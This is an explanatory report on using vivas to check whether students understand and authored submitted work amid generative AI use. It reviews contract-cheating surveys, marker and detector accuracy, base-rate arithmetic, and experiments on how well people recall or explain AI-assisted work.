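# Oral examinations as a defence against AI-generated submissions

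## What is a viva on submitted work, and why are universities using it again?

A viva is a live examination in which a student answers questions about work they have submitted, such as an essay, a computer program, a set of engineering problems or a doctoral thesis. The word is short for the Latin *viva voce*, "with the living voice". Universities have become interested in vivas again since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, because a student can now hand in polished work without doing the thinking behind it.

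Oral examination is an old practice. Medieval scholars learned through lectures and formal disputations (Wright and Ji, 2026, *AI has universities talking about oral assessment*), and many European countries have long treated the viva as a standard form of assessment (Clarke and Pearson, 2026, *Process and Product*). British universities preferred written work and came to associate the viva with the doctorate, where candidates submit a thesis and then defend it before internal and external examiners. Fawcett (2026), in *Rethinking doctoral assessment for a changing PhD*, describes this model as broadly consistent for decades.

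Christopher Schaffer uses oral defences in his undergraduate biomedical engineering course at Cornell University. He spent three years comparing his students' results on the assignments with ChatGPT's, and by 2025 ChatGPT consistently did better than every student in the class, as Gifford (2026) reports in *How Old-School Testing Is Helping Stop Modern-Day Cheating*. That autumn Schaffer added a 20-minute oral defence to the course's six take-home assignments. A student might design a circuit for a sensor that detects eyelid spasms, hand in a diagram, and then explain the design aloud to Schaffer or a teaching assistant. None of the problems has a single correct answer, so the examiner can always ask about trade-offs. The examiner gives a score from one (unsatisfactory) to four (excellent), and students who struggle because of nerves may try again.

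Schaffer and the assistants no longer grade the written problem sets, only the defences, according to Gecker (2026) in *‘You won’t be able to AI your way through an oral exam’*. With 70 students, one round of defences takes a little over 23 hours of questioning, and six rounds take 140 hours.

Schaffer was pleased with how the class performed, but other teachers have had worse conversations with their students. Gecker writes that instructors across the United States are receiving perfect take-home work from students who cannot explain it when asked. Panos Ipeirotis, a business professor at New York University, reported the same problem in a December 2025 blog post quoted by Gifford. After two follow-up questions, many students who had submitted good, carefully organised work could not account for "basic choices" in it. Ipeirotis thought the gap was too consistent to blame on nerves or bad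 luck. He concluded that the written work was not measuring what teachers thought it measured, which is a weaker claim than saying that the students had cheated. These accounts are teachers' impressions, without counts or a comparison group.

### Understanding and authorship

A viva tests fairly directly whether a student understands the work. The examiner has to infer from the answers whether the student also produced it, and that inference can be wrong in both directions. One student might have an AI system write a program, study it line by line, and explain it well a few days later, while another might write every line alone and, three weeks later, be unable to say why the loop starts at one.

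In this report, outsourced work is submitted work that another person or an AI system wholly or mostly produced. A genuine author is a student who did the submitted work, even if they understand it poorly. Contract cheating, the older term, means having a third party, paid or unpaid, do academic work and submitting it as one's own.

The ambiguity is acceptable in Schaffer's course. Students may collaborate early on and may use AI as a starting point for finding sources. Schaffer told Gecker that the defence gives students an incentive to do the work, or at least to understand it well enough to explain it. A student who outsourced a problem set and then mastered it could therefore earn a four. A teacher of circuit design might reasonably accept that result, but a misconduct panel could not.

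The choice of questions matters too. The University of Waterloo's *Implementing Oral Assessments* suggests asking students why they chose an approach, what they were doing at a given step, what would change under a different condition, and how they would handle a new but similar problem. Anyone who knows the subject could answer the last two, even if they had only just read the submission. Asking why the student chose an approach deals more directly with how the work was produced, but a well-prepared student can still give a plausible reason for a choice that somebody else made.

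Proposals for more vivas often conflate checking understanding with checking authorship. *Should oral examination be reimagined in the era of AI?*, a paper from the University of Plymouth, recommends oral exams for undergraduates both to verify comprehension and to strengthen academic integrity. An oral exam checks comprehension more or less by design, but the claim that it also catches or deters people who outsource their work needs its own empirical evidence.

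### Three uses of a viva

At Cornell the viva is a marked part of every student's assessment, so taking it does not imply suspicion. A low score means that the student explained the work poorly, and any effect on cheating is a by-product. Emily Hammer, who teaches Middle Eastern languages and cultures at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly pairs oral exams with written papers. Hammer forbids AI in the writing, admits to the class that the ban is unenforceable, and warns that students who did not write their papers will probably find the oral very stressful. But Hammer told Gecker that the exams exist because students are losing skills, not to prevent cheating.

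A department can instead question a random sample of students, say one in five, which takes much less staff time. Sampling is meant to discourage outsourcing, since any student might be called, and to let staff estimate how many students in the whole class cannot explain what they handed in. Because selection is random, being called does not imply suspicion.

An authorship interview is a viva that staff hold because they already suspect that the student did not do the work. Its purpose is to establish authorship, and a penalty may follow. The OIA, which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, reminds universities in a casework note on AI and misconduct that they have a responsibility to investigate such concerns fairly. Authorship interviews therefore need procedural rules that an ordinary marked viva does not. A halting answer that would lose a Cornell student a point or two can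 become evidence of misconduct in an authorship interview.

### Five terms for judging a viva

Examiners can be fairly good at spotting outsourced work and still accuse many innocent students, as an invented example shows. Suppose a department questions 200 students, 20 of whom handed in outsourced work. The base rate, meaning the share of students questioned whose work was outsourced, is 10%. The examiners mark as suspect 15 of the 20 who outsourced their work, a detection rate (also called sensitivity) of 75%. They also wrongly mark as suspect 18 of the 180 genuine authors, a false-positive rate of 10%.

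Of the 33 students now under suspicion, 18 did their own work, even though those rates sound respectable.

If 100 of the 200 students had outsourced their work, examiners with the same accuracy would catch 75 of them and wrongly suspect 10 genuine authors, so they would be right about 75 of the 85 students they suspected. Staff who hold authorship interviews rely on a base rate this high, since they question only people they already suspect. But the base rate is this high only if those suspicions are reasonably accurate, and markers and AI-text detectors both have known limits.

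If the department questions 40 students at random from its original class of 200, in which 20 submitted outsourced work, it can expect to question about 4 of those 20 and catch 3. Random vivas therefore have to work mainly by deterring students from outsourcing, if they work at all.

Reliability is the degree to which a student would get the same result with a different examiner, with different questions or on a different day. Suppose a second examiner questions the same 200 students and also lists 33 suspects, but only 15 names appear on both lists. Then 36 students are named on only one list, and whether they are suspects depends on the examiner.

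Validity is the degree to which a result supports the conclusion someone draws from it. Two examiners could agree on all 33 names, which would be perfect reliability, even if 18 of those students had done their own work. The same result may also be valid for one conclusion and not for another. It might support the conclusion that the 33 students could not explain their work, but not that they did not do it, because most of them did.

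Even the conclusion about understanding is uncertain, because students have to show their understanding by talking. Wright and Ji interviewed Yang Yang of the London School of Economics (LSE), who separates communication skills from intellectual understanding and wants to assess how students think. Examiners can leave verbal polish out of the marking criteria, and Wright and Ji agree that this may be right. But students who are new to academic discussion may still struggle to show what they know.

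### Why vivas are coming back

The most quoted figures on student AI use in the United Kingdom come from annual surveys by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank. *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) polled 1,041 students and found that 88% used generative AI for assessments, up from 53% a year earlier. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time undergraduates in December 2025 and found that the share had reached 94%.

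Most of the AI use that Stephenson and Armstrong recorded falls short of outsourcing, so the 94% figure does not measure how many students outsource their work. In the survey, 61% of students had asked an AI assistant to explain concepts and 49% had used AI to summarise an article. A quarter had generated text and edited it before putting it into assessed work, and 12% had included AI text directly, up from 8% in 2025 and 3% in 2024. Even the 12% is a poor guide to the rate in any particular class. The question was whether students had *ever* done this, a pasted sentence counts the same as a pasted essay, and students who outsource a great deal have some reason not to admit it. The surveys do establish that nearly every student now has access to AI and is used to using it. About 42% agreed that AI-generated content would get a good grade in their subject, though only 25% of arts and humanities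 students did.

On 11 November 2026, England's university regulator, the Office for Students, published *Making AI work for students* (2026), which reports research it carried out between June and September with Advance HE, a body that supports university teaching. The regulator concluded that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without demonstrating the knowledge and skills being assessed. It added that AI detection tools are not consistently reliable, and that universities usually cannot establish for certain whether a student has followed the AI policy. It thinks the most effective remedy will often be secure assessment, meaning assessment that prevents students from using AI. Wright and Ji point out that the accompanying guidance lists vivas as a secure form, along with presentations and performance-based assessments.

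The research behind this consisted of conversations with just over 300 people from at least 127 institutions, including 91 students or student representatives, according to *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI* (McVitty, 2026). These conversations are good evidence that staff and students across the country see the same problem, but they cannot show how often vivas, or any other method, detect AI-generated work. McVitty found the conclusions fairly obvious and thought that universities, short of money and without a roadmap, needed more help with the "how" than with the "what".

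Others objected to the remedy. Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, called a push back towards in-person assessment the "worst thing" universities could do about AI (Times Higher Education, *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’*, 2026). Rust (2026) argued in *Don't throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater* that universities can protect the integrity of assessment without scrapping coursework and going back to traditional exams. A viva on submitted work largely avoids Rust's objection because students still do the coursework, which is a good part of its appeal over traditional exams.

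Some universities had acted before the regulator commented. The LSE says in its *Staff FAQs on the use of GenAI in teaching, learning and assessment* that unsupervised take-home coursework cannot reliably verify learning, because nobody can reliably detect the use of generative AI. It therefore requires some observed assessment in every programme, and puts the current share elsewhere at between 25% and 60%. Vivas count towards the requirement, as do closed-book exams and coursework in which students hand in outlines and drafts along the way. Under the University of Bath's "two lane" rule, an assessment must either take place in a closed, AI-free setting or be designed on the assumption that students will use AI. Fleming and Harrison-Graves (2026) describe the rule in a companion post, also called *Making AI work for students*.

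European business schools are switching to oral defences and pen-and-paper tests because their deans worry about "cognitive surrender", in which students let AI do their thinking for them, according to Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026). Oral exams were never a normal part of undergraduate study in the United States, but some colleges adopted them during the COVID-19 pandemic over concerns about online cheating, and Gecker reports that interest has intensified since ChatGPT appeared. Cornell and Pennsylvania now run workshops to teach staff how to conduct oral exams. British academics have no tradition of oral assessment below the doctorate, so they are "scrambling", as Clarke and Pearson put it, for designs that are practical, work for large classes and do not exclude some students.

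## What did contract-cheating research show about spotting outsourced work?

Researchers were testing whether anyone noticed outsourced work well before ChatGPT. Clarke and Lancaster introduced the term "contract cheating" in their 2006 paper *Eliminating the successor to plagiarism?*. They had monitored RentACoder, a website where customers posted programming jobs and contractors bid for them, and identified 12.3% of the requests as contract cheating. Of the 236 buyers they traced, 8.1% had made only one request, and over half had requested between two and seven pieces of work.

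Those requests were public, so anyone could count them. By 2020 students had cheaper and more discreet options. For *Contract Cheating in Computer Science*, Manoharan and Speidel paid the tutoring company Chegg 20 US dollars a month and uploaded questions that plainly came from current coursework. They quickly received good answers to introductory computing problems, and nobody at the company flagged the questions.

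Generative AI has since mostly replaced "homework help" services, according to *Substantiating contract cheating* (2026), a guide from TEQSA, Australia's higher education regulator. TEQSA has also seen a substantial fall in traffic to contract-cheating websites, but it has been blocking those sites too, so AI may not account for the whole fall.

### How many students outsource their work?

Most estimates of how common contract cheating is come from asking students. *How Common Is Commercial Contract Cheating in Higher Education* (Newton, 2018) pooled 71 survey samples with 54,514 participants, dating back to 1978. On average, 3.52% admitted paying someone to do their work. The figure was 15.7% in samples from 2014 onwards, but Newton warned that students may just have become more willing to report cheating of every kind. Most of the surveys also had weaknesses that would lead students to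 under-report, such as low response rates and no guarantee of anonymity.

Quesnel and Stoesz (2025), in *How well do students know their writing?*, put the self-reported rate of contract cheating at roughly 2 to 4%, compared with 8 to 11.5% from newer methods that reward honesty and correct for under-reporting. Guy Curtis, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, led the survey of 4,098 Australian students that produced the higher figures. The researchers gave money to charities that the students chose, and told half the students that truthful answers would increase the donation (Times Higher Education, *Self-confessed cheats 'the tip of the iceberg'*, 2021).

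The researchers scored truthfulness with Bayesian truth serum, a method that the economist Drazen Prelec developed. Respondents answer a question and also predict how other people will answer it. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted. Students who have bought an essay tend to give higher estimates of how common this is than other students do, so they should expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts, and therefore expect to score best by answering truthfully.

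Almost two and a half times as many students admitted buying work in the incentive group as in the other group. Curtis's team estimated that about 8% of students buy work, combining the students' answers with an allowance for cheats who never confess and with students' guesses about how many of their peers cheat. The difference in admissions is the firmer result because it comes from comparing two groups who answered the same question, while the 8% also depends on how well students can guess how many of their classmates cheat.

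The 11.5% at the top of the range refers instead to handing in ready-made work from commercial file-sharing sites. Here the incentive made little difference to what students admitted. Curtis thought students found file-sharing more acceptable, so presumably they had less to hide.

Estimates of outsourcing also depend on how it is defined. TEQSA's *Good Practice Note* (2026) describes two surveys of more than 10,000 students each, in which researchers counted file-sharing and help from friends and family as well as paid work. They estimated that between 7 and 12% of students had outsourced something. In two large Australian studies, students who speak English as an additional language were over-represented among those who cheated. This complicates the use of vivas, because some of these students will also find it hardest to explain their own work aloud.

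Students also underreport cheating with AI. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, surveyed Vietnamese undergraduates using a list experiment. One group reports only how many statements on a harmless list are true of them, and another does the same with the sensitive statement added. The difference between the two averages estimates the share of people to whom the sensitive statement applies, without anyone having to confess individually. When asked directly, 9.6% of the students said they had cheated with ChatGPT, while the list experiment put the share at 23.7%.

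A modified list experiment by Newton in the United Kingdom estimated that 22% of students used AI to cheat in 2023/24, although the uses they reported were not always clearly cheating. Direct questions still produce lower numbers. An analysis of survey data from 95,000 students at 20 American universities found that 9% had used AI to cheat, according to The Star's *'Very serious': Researchers sound alarm over AI misuse at university* (2026).

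In a 2024 survey of more than 2,100 Australian students, 14% had copied AI text without acknowledgement. Curtis (2026) points out in *Does AI mean more uni students are plagiarising their work?* that most of them had also plagiarised in some other way, and that AI was the only form of plagiarism for just 2% of students. Like the British survey figures on AI use, these estimates count students who have cheated at some point, so none of them is the base rate for a particular viva.

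### Where students think outsourcing is unlikely

Clarke and Lancaster had urged universities to redesign assessments so that students could not outsource them. Vivas look like an obvious way to do this, and the evidence people usually cite for them is *Contract cheating and assessment design*, in which Bretag, Harper and colleagues surveyed 14,086 students and 1,147 educators at eight Australian universities. The students said how likely they thought contract cheating was in each of 13 kinds of task, and the educators said which of those tasks they set.

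About a third of the students thought cheating likely on assignments that counted heavily or had a short deadline, according to *Educators need more resources to tackle contract cheating in universities*, a press summary of the study. The figure was 19% for tasks that called for research and analysis, and 10% for tasks that built professional skills. Students thought contract cheating least likely on vivas, work done in class, personalised tasks and reflections on a practical placement, which were also the tasks that staff set least often. At least some students thought cheating likely on each kind of task, as The Conversation's *Doing away with essays won’t necessarily stop students cheating* notes.

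The ranking in the Bretag surveys records students' opinions. Students may have rated vivas as they did because a viva seems hard to fake, or because few of them had ever taken one. The researchers did not test whether a viva would expose someone who had bought an essay, so the surveys contain no detection rate. An official infographic from TEQSA (2022) still cites the surveys when it recommends vivas as a task that students are less likely to outsource, but they support that only as a report of what students believe.

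Harper, Bretag and a colleague returned to the same surveys to compare the cheating that students admitted with the cheating that staff had caught. Seven of the ten kinds of cheating that students most often reported involved help in exams, while the ten that staff most often detected all involved assignments, according to Times Higher Education's *Cheats ‘exploiting false sense of security’ in exams* (2020). The low rate of detection in practical and oral exams particularly worried the researchers. Staff also reported sham essays at twice the rate that students admitted to them. Either students were under-reporting or staff were suspecting some genuine authors, but the surveys don't show which.

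Bretag told Times Higher Education that lecturers tend to blame a wooden oral performance on poor presenting when the student does not actually know the work. That no doubt happens, but an examiner who treated her remark as a rule would wrongly suspect a nervous student who had done all the work alone.

### Can markers spot bought work?

Markers who are not looking for bought work seem to miss it. Lines gave markers 26 history essays from contract-cheating websites without mentioning cheating, and the markers suspected none of them. Most of the essays passed, and 23 had acceptable results in Turnitin's text-matching software, which compares submissions with existing sources and so finds few matches in an essay written to order. Medway, Roper and Gillooly had ten unsuspecting markers grade two bought assignments, and none of them suspected cheating either.

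*Can training improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?* (Dawson and Sutherland-Smith, 2018) describes a pilot and a main study, and reports the effect of telling markers what to look for. In the pilot, seven markers each read the same 20 psychology assignments, six of them bought. In the main study, 15 markers from psychology, nutrition, marketing and biology each judged 20 assignments in their own subject, again with six bought. They then attended a three-hour workshop and each judged 20 new assignments, making 600 decisions across the two rounds.

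| Round | Markers | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Share of suspicions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 7 | 62% | 4% | 87% |
| Main study, before the workshop | 15 | 58% | 17% | 59% |
| Main study, after the workshop | 15 | 82% | 13% | 73% |

At the workshop, markers from the same course debated the four assignments that had caused the most mistakes in the first round. They learned whether each one was outsourced only after deciding for themselves, and then wrote a shared list of warning signs. The rise in the detection rate was statistically significant, but the small fall in false positives was not.

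The workshop may not explain all of the improvement. Every marker attended it, so there was no untrained group for comparison, and practice or an easier second batch could also have helped. Results varied widely between subjects. The marketing markers went from detecting 33% of the bought work to detecting all of it, but there were only two of them, and they made just 12 decisions between them in each round. The researchers also had to assume that the students who volunteered their "genuine" assignments had written them.

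The last column of the table depends heavily on the share of assignments that were bought, which Dawson and Sutherland-Smith set at 30% to get enough of them to analyse. If 1,000 students handed in an essay and 80 had bought theirs, close to Curtis's 8%, markers as accurate as the trained group would correctly suspect about 66 of the 80 and wrongly suspect about 120 of the other 920. Only 35% of the students they suspected would have bought their essay. Markers in an ordinary term might be less suspicious than markers who know that a researcher has planted bought work, but they would probably also catch less of it.

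When staff call students to authorship interviews on a marker's hunch alone, most of those students may well have written their own work. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith warned that a marker's judgement is not necessarily enough to prove an allegation. They suggested vivas as one way to follow up a suspicion, but noted practical difficulties and a concern about how second-language speakers would perform. They did not test how well vivas work for this purpose.

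TEQSA likewise tells investigators to treat a marker's suspicion as a reason to investigate. Its guide recommends combining interviews with records of how the work was written, such as logins to the university's learning system and the codes that Microsoft Word attaches to each editing session, which can reveal that a student pasted in a large block of text. Such records are more direct evidence of authorship than the quality of the prose, although the student may have pasted the block from their own draft in another file.

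### Can markers and software spot AI text?

Bought essays were often bad, which may have made them easier for markers to spot than AI work. Deakin University's *Don't believe Good Morning America* reports that the work its researchers bought was of very low quality overall. AI work can be very good, as Schaffer found at Cornell. A marker may still suspect work that seems too good for a particular student, but only if the marker knows what that student usually writes.

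Researchers at the University of Reading submitted AI-generated work for assessment at their own university, and 94% of it went undetected, according to News Sniffer's *Revealed*, an archived news report from 2025. The markers did not know about the test, so it is closer to the work of Lines and Medway than to the Deakin experiments. Peter Scarfe, one of the Reading researchers, said that suspected AI use differs from plagiarism because there is no copied source to confirm it.

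People who know AI text well and are looking for it can do far better. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid experienced users to judge 300 articles. The majority vote of five of them was wrong on only one article. But few departments can have five people read every essay. Each article was also written entirely by a human or a machine, whereas much student work is a mixture.

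Detection software also has a mixed record. In *Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text*, Weber-Wulff and colleagues (2023) tested 14 tools and found that none reached 80% accuracy. Both the detectors and the models whose text they have to recognise have changed since then. Some detectors have also wrongly flagged second-language writers more often than native speakers.

Turnitin's figures show the share of work its software flagged as AI-written, though they are sometimes taken as evidence of how much students outsource. Nobody checked them against what the students had done, and some of the flagged work may have been within the rules. Scoop's *Turnitin Data Shows Transparency About AI Use Benefits Students And Educators* reports that the detector classed 14.8% of English-language submissions as at least 80% AI-written between October 2025 and February 2026, against 3.3% in the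 middle of 2023. Part of the rise may come from the detector, because Turnitin used different versions in 2023 and 2025. *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (Jha, 2026) reports that 10% of Australian submissions up to April 2026 were flagged as more than 80% AI-written.

There is also little sign in the survey Curtis describes that AI detectors deter students. Two of the six universities used them, and students there admitted copying from AI at about the same rate as students at the other four.

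### Fraudulent theses that passed a defence

Doctoral candidates in Russia and much of continental Europe have long had to defend their theses before a panel, often in public. Cases of fraud discovered after the defence therefore provide a rough natural test of whether live questioning exposes fraud.

The largest collection comes from Dissernet, a network of Russian scientists, journalists and other volunteers who began work in 2013. They use software to compare theses with earlier ones, then check the matches by hand. They have documented extensive copying in thousands of theses, most of which had earned their authors a degree after a public defence. In one case, according to Dissernet, a member of parliament had taken a thesis on the confectionery industry and replaced "chocolate" with "beef", leaving the data unchanged. A couple of questions about the data at the defence should have exposed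 the copying.

Dissernet's volunteers repeatedly found the same supervisors and dissertation councils in these cases, which suggests that some examiners were complicit in the fraud and may not have wanted to ask questions that could expose it. Such cases are better evidence of corruption on panels than of what an honest examiner could detect.

The German politician Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg passed his doctoral examination in law at the University of Bayreuth in 2007 with the highest distinction. In 2011 Andreas Fischer-Lescano, a law professor who was reviewing the published thesis, found copied passages. Volunteers found many more, and the university withdrew the degree. Someone who assembles a thesis from other people's passages has at least had to read them, and may be able to discuss them well enough to pass an oral examination before an honest panel.

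These cases show that people can pass a defence with work that is not their own, but researchers cannot calculate a detection rate from them. Nobody knows how many fraudulent theses examiners stopped, or how many candidates wrote their own because they dreaded the questions. Text comparison also misses theses written from scratch by a competent ghostwriter, because there is no earlier document to match. To measure how often questioning detects outsourced work, researchers need to know beforehand which candidates did their own.

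## Can students answer questions about work they did not produce?

Researchers running an experiment know who did the work because they decide who gets help. Several teams have had some people write an essay or a program with AI and others with less AI or none, then tested everyone on what they had made. They asked people to quote from their work, answer quizzes or find planted errors. These tests are not real vivas, but they do test the memory and reasoning that a viva depends on.

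### What doing the work leaves behind

A viva can reveal who did the work only if doing it teaches the student things that reading it does not. A student who writes an essay on rent control has chosen one argument over another, wasted an afternoon on a useless source, and moved a paragraph because it gave away the conclusion. The student may remember some of this weeks later. Little of it shows in the finished essay, so a student who bought the essay could not learn most of it by reading.

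Auth+, a program that quizzes students on their own submissions, is based on the premise that writing builds episodic memories, which are memories of one's own past experiences (*Promoting Authentic Authorship and Academic Integrity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Older evidence supports the related claim that people usually recognise material they came up with themselves better than material they only read or heard. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) notes that psychologists call this the generation effect.

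Some questions depend on these memories much more than others. Asking a student to complete a sentence from the introduction tests memory for exact wording. Asking for the essay's main objection to rent control tests memory for gist, the overall sense of the text. Asking how the argument would change if landlords could turn their flats into hotels tests reasoning, and an economist could answer that after reading the essay once.

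Quesnel and Stoesz point out that people remember exact wording less well than meaning from the start, and also forget it faster. A question about wording may therefore catch a student who never read the essay they handed in, but it will also be hard for a student who wrote the whole essay a month ago.

### Quoting an essay minutes after writing it

In the most debated of these experiments, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 54 people into three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, another could use web searches but no AI, and the last had no tools. Everyone had 20 minutes to answer a question from an American college entrance test, such as whether true loyalty requires unconditional support. The researchers recorded brain activity during the writing and interviewed each person straight afterwards.

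Interviewers asked people to quote any sentence from their essay without looking at it. After the first session, nobody in the ChatGPT group quoted a sentence correctly, while 16 of the 18 people in the group without tools and 15 in the web search group did.

In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that the study needed about 159 participants and found that the original paper gives opposite quoting results for a later session in two places. The small sample matters less for the first session, where the gap was 0 against 16 out of 18, than for the brain recordings. For anyone planning a viva, the more serious objection is that quoting one sentence does not show whether a person understood the essay. The interviewers also asked people to summarise their main arguments, which is much closer to what an examiner would ask, but Stanković and colleagues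 note that the original paper does not report how well anyone did.

Kosmyna and colleagues also report that half of the ChatGPT group told interviewers the essay was entirely their own, and that six people valued ChatGPT mainly as a language aid. One of them had used it to check grammar and said that everything else came "from the brain". None of these people could quote a sentence correctly either, so a test based on quoting would have wrongly marked them as suspect if they were right about how much they had contributed.

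### What people remember after a few days

Vivas usually take place days or weeks after the student hands in the work. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave computer science undergraduates three short programming tasks and analysed the results of 55 students, 29 of whom could use ChatGPT and 26 of whom could use Google with its AI features switched off. They then answered ten open questions about the tasks and their own solutions, without seeing their code, and answered the same questions again 48 hours later.

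The ChatGPT users wrote better programs, scoring 89% against 69% for the group without AI, but remembered less about them. Their first answers scored 41%, against 53% for the other group, and their answers two days later scored 39%, against 52%. Scores varied a lot within each group, so a random student from the group without AI would outscore a random ChatGPT user only about seven times in ten.

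The first question asked students to recall a line of code from their own submission:

| Group | When asked | Accurate | Partial | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (26 students) | Immediately | 22 | 3 | 1 |
| No AI (26 students) | 48 hours later | 17 | 8 | 1 |
| ChatGPT (29 students) | Immediately | 14 | 8 | 7 |
| ChatGPT (29 students) | 48 hours later | 13 | 4 | 12 |

If an examiner had asked for a line of code after 48 hours and suspected everyone who could not give one accurately, the examiner would have suspected 16 of the 29 ChatGPT users (55%) and 9 of the 26 students who had worked without AI (35%). Suspecting only the students who remembered nothing would have been much fairer, because that group included 12 ChatGPT users (41%) and one of the others (4%). But Bergh and Vassar did not test these differences statistically, and a rate based on one student could easily change in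 a larger class. The ChatGPT users also had not fully outsourced the work, since they considered 45% of the code their own on average.

Recognising work is much easier than recalling it. Zindulka and colleagues asked 184 adults in Britain and the United States to work on 40 short solutions each to problems such as plastic in the oceans. Each solution needed an idea and a sentence describing it, and a chatbot supplied half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones and said which they remembered working on. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that people had about a 98% chance of recognising an item they had produced unaided, and an 88% chance when the chatbot had supplied both the idea and the sentence. Participants also claimed to remember about a quarter of the new sentences. A student's claim to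 recognise a paragraph is therefore very weak evidence that the student wrote it.

### Reasoning about the work

Programmers can often work out what code does without having written it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Oertel, Klünder and Hebig measured how much having written the code helps. Their 35 participants, who were students, academic staff and professional developers, wrote one short program alone and another with an AI chatbot. For a third task, they only read the description. The researchers then planted errors in both programs and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participants to find them.

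People found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written alone, 80% in code they had written with the chatbot, and 66.9% in code they had never seen. They said they had spotted 59% of the errors they found in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% of those they found in the chatbot code. Authorship helped, but people still found most of the errors in unfamiliar code, though they took just over four minutes, compared with about two. These programs were very short, and a stranger would probably struggle more with a term's project.

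*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of question. The researchers had 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Half used a coding agent, an AI system that edits the user's files directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Each student then took a multiple-choice quiz on their own code.

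Students who had used the agent did much worse at recognising which elements were in their code, picking their own version from two that did the same thing, and explaining what a given snippet was for. They did not do clearly worse when asked what would happen if the snippet changed. The University of Waterloo recommends asking what would change under a different condition. Such questions may test understanding well, but in this experiment they did not distinguish students who had written their code from those who had not. Each student answered at most three of them, though, and an examiner who can keep asking follow-up questions might be better able to tell the two groups apart.

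People who use AI for a task can also learn less about the subject. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library (ready-made code for handling several tasks at once) and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and the group that had used the assistant scored about four points lower. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people working without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

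Five of Oertel's participants gave a similar explanation for why their own code was easier to check. One said that they had "already made the mistakes" and so knew what to look out for. This fits the idea that people remember useful things from failed attempts, although the evidence is only what the participants believed had helped them.

### Can a student prepare for the questions?

In most of these experiments, participants did not know they would be questioned. Oertel's and Balepur's teams deliberately did not tell them, so that nobody would study the code more than usual. Students normally know about a viva in advance, and someone who has bought an essay has good reason to study it first.

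Advance warning of a test can make a large difference to how much people remember. Oertel and colleagues describe three earlier experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, each with 172 people, in which those who handed over part of a task's mental work to an external aid did worse on an unexpected memory test. The disadvantage almost disappeared among people who knew the test was coming.

Something similar happened in Kosmyna's experiment once participants knew, from the second session on, that they would be asked for a quotation. Most people in every group then said they could give one. All 18 ChatGPT users failed to quote correctly in the first session, and 6 still failed in the third. Practice may also have helped, but nobody had taught them how to remember essays.

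Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of how people used the assistant. Four developers had it write the code and pasted in the result, and they averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood what it had written. They averaged 86%, the highest of any pattern of AI use the researchers identified. Two people are too few to establish a rate, and they may have been unusually curious or able, but they show that someone can get code from an AI system and know the material well soon afterwards.

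Brenda Stoesz, Matthew Quesnel and colleagues at the University of Manitoba ran the most direct tests of preparation, a series of laboratory experiments using Auth+. The software asks students to pick out their own sentences, tell their original sentences from altered versions, and fill in missing words. In the version the team had earlier piloted with a class, a score below 75% counted as a failure that needed investigation.

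In laboratory experiments, Quesnel and Stoesz had people submit either their own writing or text by another person or an AI system, and varied whether they could study it before answering questions about it. They report as a preliminary result that people who studied outsourced text could score high enough to seem to have written it. The team presented some of this work at a conference in Canada in May 2024, but does not appear to have published the full experiments. Without the number of participants and their scores, it is impossible to say how much study was enough or how often it worked.

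*Cognitive Detection of Authentic Student Authorship with AI* (2025), written by staff at the company that makes Auth+ and university colleagues, tests the same threat to that product. Five students took quizzes under three conditions. In the "true" condition the quiz was on their own writing, in the "rote" condition it was on text they had memorised but not written, and in the "blind" condition they guessed answers about text that was not theirs. Comparing "true" with "rote" is the right way to find out whether the quiz measures authorship or just familiarity.

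Five students are too few to settle the question, however. Even if all five had failed the quiz on memorised text, the pass rate among such students could still be 45%, because at that rate all five would fail about one time in 20. The abstract gives no scores for any condition and is inconsistent about whether the students took 25 tests each or 25 in total. The company also has a commercial interest in the answer.

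An open viva may be harder to prepare for than an Auth+ quiz, because memorising sentences does not prepare a student for follow-up questions that the examiner thinks of on the spot. None of these experiments tested how well people given outsourced work and time to prepare could answer a human examiner, so the advantage of open questioning remains a reasonable guess.

### Does preparing for the viva amount to learning the material?

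Some teachers think successful preparation is nothing to worry about. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), a paper on an automated oral exam at New York University, argues that a student who can reason through a follow-up, defend a decision and adapt when challenged has shown understanding "in a way no artifact can fake". *The Theoretical Foundation of Socratic Tests* (2026) describes a teacher who asked students to defend a written critique of a paper on medical technology. The teacher was satisfied that the students needed to have understood both the critique and the paper, whether or not AI had written the critique.

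A viva is a mostly reliable test of understanding, provided that nobody is feeding the student answers. A student who can handle ten minutes of unpredictable questions about rent control knows something about the subject. Preparing for questions about outsourced work also takes time, which makes outsourcing less attractive. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the two developers who worked carefully took 24 minutes over the task, while the four who just pasted AI-generated code took 19.5.

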